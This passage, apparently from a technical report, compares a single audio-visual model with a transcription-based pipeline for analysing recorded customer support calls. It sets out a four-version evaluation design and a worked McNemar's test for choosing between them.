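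The cheapest design may combine the two approaches. The company could transcribe every call, have a language model find the moment when the customer describes the fault, and send Nemotron only the two-minute clip around it, with sound and the transcript. That would take less than three seconds by the same estimates, and the company could still use the transcript to check promises. This design would fail if the customer never mentioned the fault aloud, so the company would still need to process some calls in full.

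For this job, the mixture is a better starting point than replacing the recogniser. It uses Nemotron where sound and picture have to be interpreted together, and it doesn't require the model to tell speakers apart.

### A test that would settle the choice

A fair test would change only how the information reaches the language model. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) has a good design for speech: it compares Qwen2.5-Omni with a chain of Whisper and a Qwen2.5 language model of the same size, after training both on the same text examples. It also tests the models on perfect transcripts, which shows how much of any loss comes from transcription errors.

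The same approach would work well for Nemotron, because it can process video with sound, video without sound, or text alone. The company would need only Nemotron and Parakeet to run four versions:

| Version | What Nemotron receives for the final answer |
|---|---|
| A. One model | Video with sound |
| B. Partial chain | Silent video and Parakeet's transcript |
| C. Full chain | Parakeet's transcript and written descriptions of the video |
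| D. Full chain, corrected | A human-checked transcript and the same descriptions |

The gap between A and B shows what the sound adds to a transcript. The gap between B and C shows what the language model loses when it receives descriptions instead of pictures. The gap between C and D shows the effect of transcription errors. All four versions should use the same clips, frame rate, precision and reasoning settings.

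The company could ask one question about each of 400 of its own calls. Of these questions, 100 would depend on words, 100 on the screen, 100 on tone or background sounds, and 100 on speech and screen together. People who have watched the calls would write the correct answers. Each group should include a few noisy recordings, since noise reversed one of Billa's results. Running version A again without sound would show whether the questions in the last two groups need sound.

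Because every version answers the same questions, the useful cases are those where one is right and the other is wrong. McNemar's test, which Billa also used, compares the two counts:

*χ*² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose the single model alone is right on 40 questions (*b*) and the full chain alone is right on 20 (*c*). The result is 400 / 60, or 6.7. If the two were equally good, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so this would be fair evidence for the single model. With counts of 33 and 27, the result would be only 0.6, and the company could choose on cost or ease of checking.

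The company should also look at each group of questions separately. If the single model answers ten more questions about tone correctly than the chain does, but ten fewer about what people promised, the totals will be equal even though each design is clearly better at one kind of question.

Versions A to D test how much combining the inputs helps, but the company isn't limited to Nemotron and Parakeet. Before replacing a working system, it should run the same questions through the best chain it could use, such as Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe with Super VL, and record the time and cost of every call.
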